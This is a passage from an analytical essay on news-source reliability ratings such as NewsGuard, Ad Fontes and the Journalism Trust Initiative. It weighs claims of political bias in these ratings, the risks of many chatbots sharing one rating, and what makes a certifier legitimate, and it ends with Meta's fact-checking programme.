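The MRC has the stronger argument on that point, since a ready-made list of popular outlets is a reasonable place to start. The gap also isn't explained by one low score, because dropping The Federalist, which scored lowest at 12.5, would raise the right's average by only about two points. But popular outlets are not a random sample, and the left-leaning group includes general newspapers such as USA Today and the Washington Post. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences between general newspapers and more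 opinionated sites.

The political balance of unreliable sources can depend heavily on the sample. On Bluesky, a social network where left-leaning sources predominate, *MurkySky* (2025) found that 53% of the unreliable English-language sources were on the left and 17% on the right. NewsGuard evidently does give low scores to left-wing sites.

The MRC made a similar comparison for Ad Fontes and, according to The Daily Wire, found that the firm rated 64% of left-leaning outlets as reliable but only 32% of right-leaning ones. In *The Left and Right Agree We're Biased*, Ad Fontes Media accepts that more outlets on the left score highly, but replies that nothing shows its analysts colluding to produce that result and suggests that a shortage of right-leaning journalists could explain it. The point about collusion is a weak defence, because analysts can be biased without colluding. The firm's politically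 mixed panels of analysts are a better defence, at least against the charge of a double standard.

The MRC still treats the ratings as evidence of partisanship. Moon (2026), in *Apple & Google News Feature Outlets Favored by Ad Fontes, NewsGuard Ratings*, uses them to argue that Apple's and Google's news apps are unbalanced. But ConWebWatch points out that the MRC has never analysed the content of low-rated conservative outlets to show that they are as reliable as the high-rated liberal ones. Such an analysis would help show that the difference in ratings comes from bias rather than from a difference in reliability.

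### How a fair rater and a biased one can produce the same gap

In a hypothetical group of ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning outlets, a careful outlet deserves 90 points on accuracy alone and a careless one deserves 30. Nine of the ten left-leaning outlets are careful, so the left averages 84. The right could average 60 for any of three reasons.

| Invented case | Careful outlets on the right | Left average | Right average | Score of a careful right-leaning outlet |
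|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair rater, real difference | 5 of 10 | 84 | 60 | 90 |
| Double standard | 9 of 10 | 84 | 60 | 66 |
| Slanted criteria | 9 of 10 | 84 | 60 | 66 |

In the fair case, five of the ten right-leaning outlets really are careless and score 30, while the other five score 90, so the average is 60. Under the double standard, right-leaning outlets deserve the same average as left-leaning ones, 84, but the rater takes 24 points from every right-leaning outlet, which lowers their average to 60. With slanted criteria, the rater takes 24 points from any outlet that lacks some feature unrelated to accuracy, and only the right-leaning outlets lack it.

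Someone who sees only the averages can't tell which case is real, and an actual rater could combine all three. The fair case differs from the others in the score a careful right-leaning outlet gets. Checking this requires someone other than the rater to judge which outlets are careful.

The example also weakens one of NewsGuard's favourite replies, that it rates many conservative outlets as credible. *NewsGuard Response to Brendan Carr Letter* (Crovitz, 2024), by the company's co-founder, lists Fox News, the New York Post and National Review among them. It adds that Fox News outscores the liberal channel MSNBC and the Washington Examiner outscores the New York Times. According to the reference site InfluenceWatch, NewsGuard has also noted that it scores the MRC's own website highly. But a rater could deduct 24 points from every conservative outlet and still give the careful ones 66, above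 NewsGuard's threshold of 60.

Perfect scores are stronger evidence, because an outlet with 100 points has lost none. At the time of the first MRC study, NewsGuard gave 100 to the Deseret News, the libertarian magazine Reason and the Daily Signal, which belonged to the conservative Heritage Foundation. The MRC dismissed the Deseret News as friendly to Democrats and Reason as opposed to Donald Trump. The Daily Signal is harder to dismiss that way. NewsGuard therefore doesn't penalise every conservative outlet, though it might still be harsher towards some of them.

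### Staff donations and Chinese state media

In June 2026 the Washington Free Beacon made two further arguments in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*. The Free Beacon is conservative and has a stake in the matter, since NewsGuard gives it 80 points and it disputes the deductions.

One article found that 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers gave money to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, while six gave to Republicans. It quotes no reply from NewsGuard about the donations. The donations make bias more plausible, but they don't show that any donor changed a score. The article concedes that the ratings don't always match the staff's politics, and gives the example that Fox News scored 20 points higher than MSNBC. AllSides, in a comment that ConWebWatch quotes, suggested that bias could arise more subtly, because NewsGuard's reviewers are mostly veterans of mainstream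 journalism and naturally think well of it.

The article's other argument is that NewsGuard scores Chinese state media above some conservative American outlets. China Daily and the broadcaster CGTN each get 44.5 points, compared with 22.5 for One America News, 20 for Newsmax and 17.5 for The Federalist. Skibinski, now NewsGuard's chief operating officer, called this selection "cherry-picked" too, because many conservative outlets, including Fox News and the New York Post, score far above China Daily. Crovitz is also correct that NewsGuard rates no Chinese state outlet as credible, since 44.5 is below 60, but that doesn't answer the complaint about relative scores.

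Nearly all of the difference between the scores of China Daily and Newsmax comes from the criterion about false content, worth 22 points, on which NewsGuard passes China Daily and fails Newsmax. Without those points, China Daily would score 22.5. Yet NewsGuard says in its review that China Daily publishes misleading material on the persecution of the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region. Skibinski explained that China Daily did not publish false claims frequently enough to fail, whereas Newsmax had published "enough" of them.

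He also said that NewsGuard counts a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it. He accepted that China's control of information could therefore hide some falsehoods, but considered this better than guessing. That is a fair defence, but the rule still favours outlets whose governments suppress evidence. This is, strictly speaking, a bias, though not one between left and right. Gene Hamilton of America First Legal, a conservative legal group, told the Free Beacon that NewsGuard should not rate Chinese outlets at all.

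The effect on a chatbot depends on how the developer uses the scores. A system that blocks every source scoring below 60 excludes both China Daily and Newsmax, while one that ranks pages by score puts China Daily ahead of Newsmax, even for a question about Xinjiang.

Skibinski also said that AI companies don't license NewsGuard's data on American news sites, and that the industry has used only a product covering Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's earlier licence for the ratings, unless he meant only current customers. If he is right about current customers, the gap between left and right in NewsGuard's scores is not reaching chatbots through a licence, though a chatbot can still read the ratings on the web.

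### The evidence from NewsGuard's full database

Lühring and colleagues did the most thorough study of NewsGuard's data, covering more than 11,000 sources in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Austria, Italy, Australia and New Zealand. They compared monthly copies of the database from March 2019 to September 2024 to see how complete and stable it was and whether its labels for topic and political lean were useful.

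American sources had the lowest average score, 57, compared with 65 in France, 71 in Italy and 77 in both Germany and Austria, according to the Complexity Science Hub's press release *NewsGuard* (2025). In Germany and Austria, left-leaning sources scored nearly twice as high on average as right-leaning ones, and the press release reports a similar pattern in the United States. Lühring and colleagues found averages of 60.6 for left-leaning sources and 26.4 for right-leaning ones, according to notes on the paper on Fabio Giglietto's research website. That 34-point gap is wider than the MRC's, so Skibinski's objection to the MRC's small sample doesn't account for it.

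However, only about a third of the sources carry a political label, and most of those are American. The researchers checked the labels against their own coding and Media Bias/Fact Check's, and found 83% agreement. This suggests that NewsGuard usually identifies an outlet's politics correctly, but it doesn't show whether the reliability score is right.

The ratings have been fairly stable since 2022. NewsGuard reviewed each source every 249 days on average but changed its score only about every 570 days. The average score fell, mainly because the company added more low-scoring sites. The researchers found no political pattern among the sites missing from the database, few of which have much traffic. NewsGuard therefore doesn't seem to have created the gap by seeking out bad right-wing sites and ignoring bad left-wing ones.

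In the press release, Lühring concludes that "it seems unlikely" that NewsGuard has an inherent bias against conservative sources in choosing or scoring them. Her explanation is that the American media system contains a great many right-wing sources that don't follow professional editorial practices. The release's headline, "Study Finds No Bias Against Conservative News Outlets", is stronger than her conclusion.

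Even her wording goes somewhat beyond the data, because the researchers did not re-rate the outlets' articles, and a rater who applied a double standard consistently for five years would also have stable scores. In *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness*, the slides for a talk on the same study, Luehring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) say of the database that "it's not reproducible, and we can't validate it".

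The study also cannot rule out slanted criteria. Lühring says that small partisan sources score "objectively" lower by NewsGuard's criteria because they lack editorial practices and transparency. This is true, but it assumes the criteria are fair. The paper also found that scores on two of the criteria, false content and deceptive headlines, almost always rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. This may be because sites that publish falsehoods also write misleading headlines. But if an analyst's opinion of a site influences both decisions, one unfair judgement could lower its score by 32 points instead of 22.

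A pass mark can make political differences look much larger than they are. When the researchers repeated an earlier analysis of politicians' posts using the 2024 version of the data, the share of links posted by politicians from Germany's far-right AfD party that led to untrustworthy sites roughly doubled. Almost all of the increase occurred because one tabloid, Bild, fell below the 60-point pass mark. Results based on the full score hardly changed.

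Some evidence suggests that the low scores reflect particular outlets rather than conservatism in general. The University of Bristol's *New research shows U.S. Republican politicians increasingly spread news on social media* reports that untrustworthy sites accounted for only 0.25% of links shared by British Conservative politicians and 0.18% of those shared by Germany's centre-right MPs. Of the European parties, only the AfD resembled the Republicans. If raters marked down outlets for being conservative, conservative politicians would presumably have higher figures in every country. This isn't proof, because politicians may avoid linking to their side's worst sites.

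### Criteria that favour the centre

MBFC's critics come from the opposite direction. Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, argue that its data presents the assumptions of the powerful as neutral facts. Part of their evidence is that MBFC's credibility score gives centrist outlets more points than partisan ones.

The rule treats left and right alike, so it favours the centre rather than a party, but someone has to decide where the centre is. Economic views make up 35% of MBFC's political score and are rated from −10 for communism to +10 for unregulated capitalism. Support for strongly regulated capitalism, which many Europeans would consider moderate, scores −5.

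Political slant also has a small effect on MBFC's grade for factual reporting, because one-sidedness counts for 10% of that grade. An outlet with the worst mark for one-sidedness and perfect marks for everything else would score 1.0 and drop from "very high" to "high", even if it made no factual errors.

Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues are less convincing on press freedom, which also affects the credibility score. They list 13 countries with which the United States has strained or hostile relations and note that MBFC gives 12 of them its worst label, "total oppression". They also find that NATO members score higher on average than other countries. Like the MRC, they infer bias from unequal averages, but a gap between America's friends and enemies doesn't show that anyone treated them unfairly. The list includes North Korea, Eritrea and Iran, whose governments do suppress the press, and MBFC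 gets most of its scores by averaging two established indexes.

### Tests that could detect bias

Blind rating is the most direct test for a double standard. One group of analysts would score articles with the outlet's name, logo and design removed, and another would score the same articles with them showing. If right-leaning articles scored higher when this information was hidden, the outlet's identity would be influencing the scores.

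AllSides already runs blind surveys in which people from across the political spectrum rate outlets' political lean. In February 2023, readers placed CNN's online articles, shown without the outlet's name, in the centre, although AllSides had rated CNN "left" (AllSides, 2023). AllSides moved CNN to "lean left" after further reviews. Readers also placed One America News at "lean right", but AllSides overruled them and kept its rating of "right". The surveys show that hiding an outlet's name can produce a different rating, although they don't test reliability. They also show that the labels behind the MRC's averages involve some discretion.

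A blind test is limited because readers can often guess an outlet's politics from its vocabulary, and analysts can't judge whether a site names its owner without seeing the site. A blind test also can't detect slanted criteria, because an outlet without bylines loses points whether or not the analyst knows its name.

Matched pairs are outlets with opposite politics and similar conduct. Most of the critics' examples are poorly matched. The MRC contrasts Live Action, an anti-abortion group that scored 30, with Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and scored 75. Both deal with abortion, but the MRC did not show that they are equally accurate.

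NewsBusters' *NewsGuard Leaves USA Today’s Perfect Score Unchanged*, published on the MRC's website, starts with a better example. USA Today kept its score of 100 after the paper's own audit found that a reporter had apparently invented sources. To show a double standard, the MRC would need to find a conservative newspaper that lost points despite investigating a similar scandal just as openly.

One reasonably close pair of outlets suggests even treatment. NewsGuard takes 12.5 points from the Free Beacon for its handling of news and opinion, partly because the site doesn't disclose its conservative perspective. In February 2024 it took the same 12.5 points from the New York Times, lowering the newspaper's score from 100 to 87.5. NewsBusters argues that the Times had deserved the deduction for decades and that pressure from the Media Research Center forced the change. A single pair proves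 little either way. A proper study would draw dozens of pairs at random and have people judge each outlet's conduct before they saw its score.

A related check is whether a rater's mistakes fall equally on both sides. In June 2021 NewsGuard apologised for errors in 21 of its written reviews, some of which had called the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory a "conspiracy theory". AIER, a free-market research institute, says NewsGuard had marked sites down for reporting the theory, but Crovitz says it never lowered a score for that reason. AIER also says NewsGuard didn't publish a list of the corrections. Without one, outsiders can't count how many of the sites leaned right.

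Politically balanced panels remove the suspicion that liberal journalists are judging conservative outlets. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mosleh and four colleagues published in Nature. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users from October 2020, half of whom had shared a hashtag supporting Trump and half a hashtag supporting Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

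To see whether the two groups had behaved differently, the researchers looked at the links each group had shared to 60 news sites. Eight fact-checkers had rated how trustworthy the sites were, and their scores also appear in the comparison by Lin and colleagues. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the same sites. By both sets of ratings, the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites. The researchers found similar associations in seven other datasets, which included people from 16 countries.

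The fact-checkers also gave low ratings to some left-wing sites. In the examples in Lin and colleagues, on a scale from 0 to 1, they gave 0.03 to Common Dreams and 0.10 to Raw Story, compared with 0.14 for Newsmax and 0.18 for Breitbart, which are right-wing.

This is the best evidence against the critics' second step, because panels that include conservatives also distrust many of the sites that Trump's supporters shared. It is still indirect, because Mosleh and his colleagues measured what people shared, not whether NewsGuard scores outlets fairly, and two thirds of their sites were hyperpartisan or fake. The panels also rated whole websites, and may have marked some down because they didn't recognize them.

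A later study used judgments of individual posts instead of ratings of websites. On X, users can write notes on posts they consider misleading, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 notes proposed from January 2023 to June 2024. Republicans had written 60% of the posts that received a proposed note, and 70% of the posts whose notes both sides found helpful. If the imbalance came only from Democrats flagging their opponents, the need for agreement should have reduced it. Republicans were also not posting more than Democrats overall, according to a random sample of posts.

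Asking a language model to rate the outlets instead would not settle whether the ratings are biased, because *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* found that models' disagreements with NewsGuard also vary with an outlet's politics. The studies by Mosleh, Renault and their colleagues make it unlikely that raters' politics explain the whole gap. But they do not rule out a double standard of 10 or 20 points among outlets in the middle of the scale, where that difference can decide whether a chatbot uses an outlet.

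## What certification is and what makes it legitimate

An unfair deduction of 10 or 20 points hurts an outlet only if somebody acts on the score. How people use a judgement is also the best way to tell an opinion from a rating, a certificate or a licence.

Certification is a formal statement, on which others rely, that something meets a stated standard. A certified news outlet can display its certificate, and critics can check its conduct against the standard. A media critic who calls a newspaper careless is only giving an opinion, which has no effect unless readers agree. A source rating is also an opinion, but it uses a common scale, so other people can apply ratings to thousands of outlets without reading the reasons for them. An outlet can publish without a certificate. A licence is legal permission, and where the law requires one, publishing without it is an offence. Many countries license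 broadcasters, but democracies generally don't license newspapers or websites.

In the broad sense that matters for AI systems, a certifier is any person, organisation, crowd or system whose judgements of sources others act on. NewsGuard is therefore a certifier, even though it issues scores rather than certificates.

### How an opinion becomes a gate

According to the Czech internet company Seznam's *Report March 2026* (2026), its search engine shows a red warning before users open any of 40 sites that independent groups list as sources of misinformation. The warning appeared about 1.5 million times, and roughly 90% of users dismissed it and went to the site.

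That warning only labels a site, but Seznam's news feed excludes some sites entirely. Every news site in the feed must have a rating from the Foundation for Independent Journalism, so even a good outlet is left out if the foundation hasn't rated it. Seznam also excludes any site graded B- or C. Readers can't override these exclusions, and most will never notice them. The foundation's lists also help determine which websites Seznam's bloggers may link to. An outlet with a bad grade can therefore lose its place in the feed and its links from blogs, even though the foundation only publishes its assessment.

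NewsGuard's scores are a label when they appear beside ChatGPT's citations and a gate in NewsGuard's own chatbot, where the company excludes every source it doesn't rate as generally reliable.

Companies have reason to buy ratings from someone else, since it is cheaper than paying journalists to review thousands of sites and lets them blame a well-known rater for mistakes. But if nearly every search engine and chatbot buys the same ratings, a low-rated outlet loses most of its ways of reaching readers. The effect is close to losing a licence, although no court or regulator has considered the case.

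### One error in many systems

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same system or components. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the problem in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because everyone who uses the rule gets the same cases wrong.

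Suppose that five chatbots each judge sources for themselves, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly excluding a particular good newspaper. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five exclude it is one in 100,000. If all five instead use one rating that is wrong 10% of the time, the chance is one in ten. The average number of wrong exclusions is the same in both cases, 0.5 per good newspaper, but sharing a rating concentrates them on the same outlets. It also makes them harder to spot, because a user who suspects that something is missing learns nothing by asking a second chatbot.

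*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated the same problem in hiring, using real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used one model for the same job, 75% would have got none, since every firm would have interviewed the same people.

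Using different models does not make their judgements independent, as the 20% shows. In one of the study's datasets, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Chatbots that judged sources without any outside rating would therefore probably still share many mistakes, so the realistic figure to compare with one in ten is well above one in 100,000.

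It is hard to say how much worse. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the estimated excess agreement can virtually disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline for independence. For example, if a question has one plausible wrong answer, two unconnected models may well both give it.

There is some evidence that sharing a component leads systems to fail the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that systems did so more consistently when they were trained on the same data, though the results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed. A source rating would probably have a stronger effect than shared training data, because it can directly determine whether an outlet is included.

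A shared rating could still be the better choice if it were much more accurate than the chatbots' own judgement. Correcting it once also fixes the error in every system that uses it, but somebody must first notice the error and persuade the rater to fix it. NewsGuard's corrections on the COVID-19 laboratory-leak theory came more than a year into the pandemic.

### The Journalism Trust Initiative

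Certification usually involves several bodies. One writes a standard, an auditor checks whether an applicant meets it, and an accreditation body checks and approves the auditor. Fact-checkers have their own code and certification, but the most developed example for whole news outlets is the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI), which the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders started.

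The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published the *Journalism Trust Initiative* standard in December 2019. The listed participants include the BBC, the Associated Press, Google, Facebook, the free-speech group Article 19 and several governments and regulators. NewsGuard also took part, so the scheme is not entirely separate from the rating firms. Four people from the Russian state broadcaster RT and its French branch took part too, as did one from the Russian embassy in Paris. Helping to draft the standard doesn't certify an outlet, but RT's presence shows that a long list of participants is not proof of quality.

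The document is a workshop agreement and, according to its cover, can "in no way" count as an official standard of CEN and its members. The Journalism Trust Initiative's *FAQ* nevertheless calls it an "ISO-type" standard, after the International Organization for Standardization.

Under the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI), an outlet first assesses itself against 130 criteria and can publish the answers as a transparency report. If it wants a certificate, it then hires an outside firm to audit it. Neither JTI nor Reporters Without Borders, which launched JTI, conducts the audit. The outlet pays the auditor, as bond issuers pay credit rating agencies, although grants are sometimes available. The certificate lasts two years, with another check during that time.

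Auditors for the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI) must meet ISO/IEC 17065, an international standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. ANAB, an American accreditation body, approved the Alliance for Audited Media as the first US auditor for JTI in October 2022 (ANAB, 2022). Each EU country has one accreditation body, which its government officially recognises (European Accreditation). The chain of oversight therefore ends with accreditation bodies, which know a great deal about auditing but claim no special knowledge of which news is true.

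The audit concerns procedures. In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An outlet shall have a systematic editorial process for ensuring that its content is accurate and another for correcting mistakes. It should verify external statistics and photographs, so it could in principle skip this and still conform. One page of the public report by Český rozhlas (2025), the Czech public radio broadcaster, shows the level of detail. The questions on it cover whether there are guidelines on anonymous sources, privacy, independence from sources and diversity of sources, and whether the broadcaster tells the public why a source is anonymous. Every answer is a plain "yes". The consultancy Deloitte certified the broadcaster in September 2025.

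A JTI certificate therefore covers how a newsroom works, not how accurate its stories are, either in absolute terms or compared with a rival's. JTI's FAQ says that the scheme doesn't fact-check individual stories, and argues that responsible practices are more likely to produce reliable journalism. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the error rates of certified outlets with those of similar outlets that never applied.

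The publicity is less precise. RTÉ (2022), Ireland's public broadcaster, announced its certificate with a statement that the standard "means you know you can trust a news organisation's journalism". Reporters Without Borders' *Czech Radio becomes 13th public broadcaster to receive Journalism Trust Initiative certification* (2025) says that JTI helps people identify the most reliable sources. A developer who took these claims literally would treat a promise about procedures as a measurement of accuracy.

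The lack of a certificate means even less. More than 2,600 outlets use the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI) and over 900 have published a transparency report, according to JTI, but the audit is optional and fewer have completed it. JTI counted about thirty certified outlets in France when it announced two new auditing firms. A chatbot that admitted only certified outlets would exclude most of the world's good newspapers because they have never applied. Yet in an open letter backed by more than 190 outlets, Reporters Without Borders (2025) urged platforms to integrate the certification into their algorithms, telling them there is "no need to agonise over developing in-house solutions". Giving certified outlets a small advantage in the ranking would be easier to defend than requiring the certificate.

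The certificate may also be acquiring legal effects. By JTI's own account, the European Media Freedom Act requires very large platforms to warn an outlet certified under a standard like JTI before restricting its content, and to offer it a fast appeal. If this is right, a voluntary certificate now brings some of the privileges of a licence, though no outlet needs the certificate to publish.

### Acceptance and legitimacy

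A certifier is legitimate if others, including those who lose by its judgement, have good reason to accept that judgement. This definition is normative because it concerns what people ought to accept. Social scientists often use "legitimacy" descriptively, for what people do accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* traces the descriptive use to the sociologist Max Weber, who studied people's beliefs about authority. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025) distinguishes between asking why people put up with others' power over them and asking whether they should.

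People's acceptance of a rater can differ from what it deserves. Millions of people might accept poor-quality ratings because their browser shows them by default, and a careful rater might be unpopular with half the country because a politician attacked it. Surveys of trust in NewsGuard or JTI would therefore measure how widely people accept them, but not whether they deserve that acceptance.

Political scientists usually classify legitimacy by where it comes from. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in decisions, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation. Schmidt applies all three to the European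 Union, but they fit a source certifier reasonably well.

A certifier would gain output legitimacy from accurate ratings that improve the answers people get. The firms have decent evidence of this for outlets at the extremes, such as Reuters and Natural News, on which different raters agree, but little for outlets in the middle. JTI, which does not measure accuracy, has even less evidence.

JTI's strength is throughput legitimacy. Its criteria and the outlets' answers are public, and an outside body checks the auditors. Ad Fontes does worse here because it keeps its formula for weighting articles secret. But a good process cannot make up for bad criteria. If a rule about named owners penalises honest reporters under a dictatorship, an auditor who applies it carefully will still penalise them.

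Input legitimacy is the weakest of the three for nearly every certifier. Anyone who answered a public call could join JTI's drafting, but the participants came mostly from media companies, professional bodies, platforms and public authorities. A consumer group took part, but ordinary readers had no seats of their own. A citizens' assembly is one way to include them. MeDeMAP's *This Is How Democracy Should Work* (2026) describes a Czech assembly on the media that produced 31 proposals, including public participation in overseeing public broadcasters. A similar assembly could decide how much a rating should reward disclosure compared with accuracy, a choice of values that journalists have no special right to make.

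De Jongh and Theuns (2017) argue in *Democratic legitimacy, desirability and deficit in EU governance* that good performance makes an institution desirable but not democratically legitimate, so even excellent results can't make up for a lack of public input. Requiring democratic legitimacy seems too demanding for a browser extension that people choose to install, as it would for a restaurant guide. The argument is much stronger for a rating that most large chatbots use to filter sources, since the people it affects haven't chosen it and can't easily avoid it.

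### Whose acceptance counts

Developers have the most practical power, because a rating affects a chatbot's answers only if the developer adopts it. But a developer's choice of rater is weak evidence that the rater is legitimate, since the developer may have chosen it for its price or to avoid bad publicity.

Users have a better claim because they may act on a wrong answer, but they are badly placed to check it. According to the Pew Research Center, only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots find it easy to determine what is true. Users might agree with expert raters more often than the political fights suggest. The Reuters Institute reports a comparison of more than 200 outlets in 23 European countries, which found that the public generally trusts the outlets that experts consider accurate. However, the comparison concerns trust in outlets and did not include the United States.

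Rated outlets have the most to lose, but they can't have a veto, because hoax sites would use it. Certifiers owe them reasons that any outlet that cared about accuracy could accept, and a way to point out mistakes. In the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI), by contrast, news organisations helped write the standard and each applicant pays its own auditor, so outlets' acceptance of the standard shows little about whether it is strict enough.

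The wider public includes people who never use a chatbot. If AI systems exclude a town's only newspaper and it closes as a result, residents who read it on paper lose it too. A scheme used in several countries also needs legitimacy in each of them. *Digital Trust Initiatives* (Mazzoli, 2023) compares JTI, NewsGuard and The Trust Project, a consortium of news outlets that display a common mark, and finds that such schemes are largely untested in emerging democracies. An American developer that adopts one of them worldwide is imposing it on some countries where it hasn't been tested.

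### Should AI systems follow the people who know better?

The usual case for using expert ratings is short:

1. Some people know better than others which sources are reliable.
2. Developers can identify those people.
3. AI systems should therefore follow their judgement.

A journalist who has spent a week examining a website's ownership and corrections will usually judge its reliability better than someone who has seen only a headline.

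In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund grants that some people may know better than others how to govern, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. My neighbour may know more about nutrition than I do, but that doesn't give them the right to decide what I eat. Estlund argues that political power needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept, and that reasonable people can suspect any proposed group of experts of undetected biases.

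Estlund is writing about governments, which can force people to obey. A NewsGuard score beside a cited page doesn't force anyone to do anything, so his objection barely applies to it. The objection applies more strongly when a chatbot omits the page without telling users, and most strongly when every major chatbot omits it, because users then can't switch to one that includes it.

The second step has a problem of its own, which Alvin Goldman set out in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice has to choose between two experts who disagree, but lacks the knowledge to judge what they say. Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence that the novice might use, and all of them apply to someone choosing between raters:

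- The experts' arguments. A novice can see who answers objections, but a fluent speaker may simply be better at debating.
- Agreement from other experts. This counts for much less if the others are copying, and several lists of unreliable sites draw on one another.
- Credentials and the opinions of those who assess experts. Accreditation belongs here, but JTI's accreditation concerns skill in auditing rather than knowledge of which outlets are accurate.
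- Interests and biases, such as NewsGuard's customers or its staff's political donations. These are a reason to look harder, though they don't show that a score is wrong.
- Track record. Goldman considers this perhaps the best evidence, because a novice who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether one happens.

Blind checks of claims from high-rated and low-rated outlets would give raters a track record. Developers have good reason to run such a test before they license a rating, because they can afford to and users generally can't.

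Joseph Raz's earlier work offers a way to answer Estlund. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that an authority is normally legitimate for a person if following it would help them act on their own reasons better than working things out alone would, so that the authority serves the person's aims instead of replacing them.

Raz also holds that a directive from such an authority should replace the person's own weighing of the reasons, rather than being added to it. Simple arithmetic supports this, although it sounds servile. Suppose a user can tell good sources from bad ones 70% of the time and a rater can do it 85% of the time. A user who always follows the rater is right 85% of the time, but one who overrides the rater whenever the two disagree is right only 70% of the time, because that user is just following their own judgement.

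Raz's test has to be applied person by person and subject by subject, so it doesn't give any rater general authority. A cardiologist has little reason to follow NewsGuard on heart disease, though she might well follow it on Georgian politics. The test also considers the user's reasons, so a rating that mainly protects a developer from embarrassment does not pass. And Raz accepts that on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Most people, for example, would not let even an expert with an excellent record choose their spouse.

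### A medical question and a political one

A parent asks a chatbot whether a herbal remedy can replace insulin for a child with type 1 diabetes. The parent wants the child to live, and following medical experts serves that aim far better than weighing up websites. A novice can check the experts' track record, because children with the disease died before insulin and now usually survive with it. Doctors in countries that agree about little else give the same advice. The case also easily meets Estlund's demand, since no reasonable political view depends on the remedy working. A chatbot can exclude the page that sells the remedy, and should tell the parent plainly that stopping insulin is dangerous.

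Medical claims, however, should be judged by medical experts. Seznam sensibly applies stricter rules to health and science in its news feed, but a rater of news sites has no particular skill in judging clinical trials. Specialists might disagree about whether a new drug helps patients over 80, for example, and a newspaper's score of 95 points would not settle the question. The chatbot should then describe the disagreement and the trials behind it.

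Suppose a voter asks whether their country should admit fewer immigrants. Part of the answer is factual. The number of people who arrived last year is on record, and reliable sources will report it more accurately than unreliable ones. The effect on wages is also a factual question, but economists disagree about it, so a chatbot needs to show the range of their findings. But neither NewsGuard nor anyone else has a track record on how much a country owes foreigners compared with its poorest citizens, and people have reason to make up their own minds about that.

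A chatbot can still exclude a site that invents crimes by immigrants, because voters on both sides of the immigration debate have reason to avoid false reports. But it should not use reliability scores to decide which accurate outlets' arguments voters see. One accurate newspaper can report every crime by an immigrant and ignore every business an immigrant starts, while another does the reverse. Both could get a perfect reliability score, so to give voters a fair picture, a chatbot has to consider what each leaves out.

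## Platform fact-checkers and the crowds replacing them

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has tried two alternatives to rating firms. In December 2016 it began paying professional fact-checkers to rate posts. In 2025 it replaced them in the United States with volunteers, who write notes on misleading posts and vote on one another's notes.

Fact-checkers and volunteers both judge single posts rather than rate sources. But Meta's software acts on fact-checkers' verdicts automatically, much as a chatbot would act on a source rating. A developer could also rate whole outlets with the formula that processes the volunteers' notes.

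### How Meta's fact-checking programme works

Meta's fact-checking programme still runs outside the United States. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, a fact-checker needs approval from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) or, in Europe, from the European Fact-Checking Standards Network. IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* lists five commitments: non-partisanship, honest corrections, and openness about sources, funding and methods. The code divides these into 31 criteria. Some are easy to verify, such as naming every funder that supplies at least 5% of revenue, while others need judgement, such as not concentrating unduly on one political side. Organisations cannot join if a government or party controls their editorial work.

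The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) acts as an accreditor, because it approves fact-checkers and not the posts they judge. An older version of its application page lists a $200 fee for applicants and a $350 payment to the outside assessor who examines them. The advisory board then needs at least six votes to approve an applicant, and approved fact-checkers reapply every year. Fact-checkers largely accredit one another, since most of the board members listed on that page come from fact-checking organisations, though they don't vote on their own organisations' applications. The Poynter Institute, a journalism non-profit, hosts the IFCN and also owns PolitiFact, one of Facebook's first fact-checking partners.

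Meta's software flags posts that may be false, based on signals such as user reports and comments expressing disbelief. Meta may show these posts lower in people's feeds before anyone reviews them. Fact-checkers choose from these posts or find others themselves, but Meta exempts opinion and politicians' speech from fact-checking.

The fact-checker then investigates, for example by calling sources or authenticating a photograph, and rates the post false, altered, partly false, missing context, satire or true. Meta wrote the rating definitions, but its *Content ratings fact-checkers use* says the company does not change fact-checkers' ratings.

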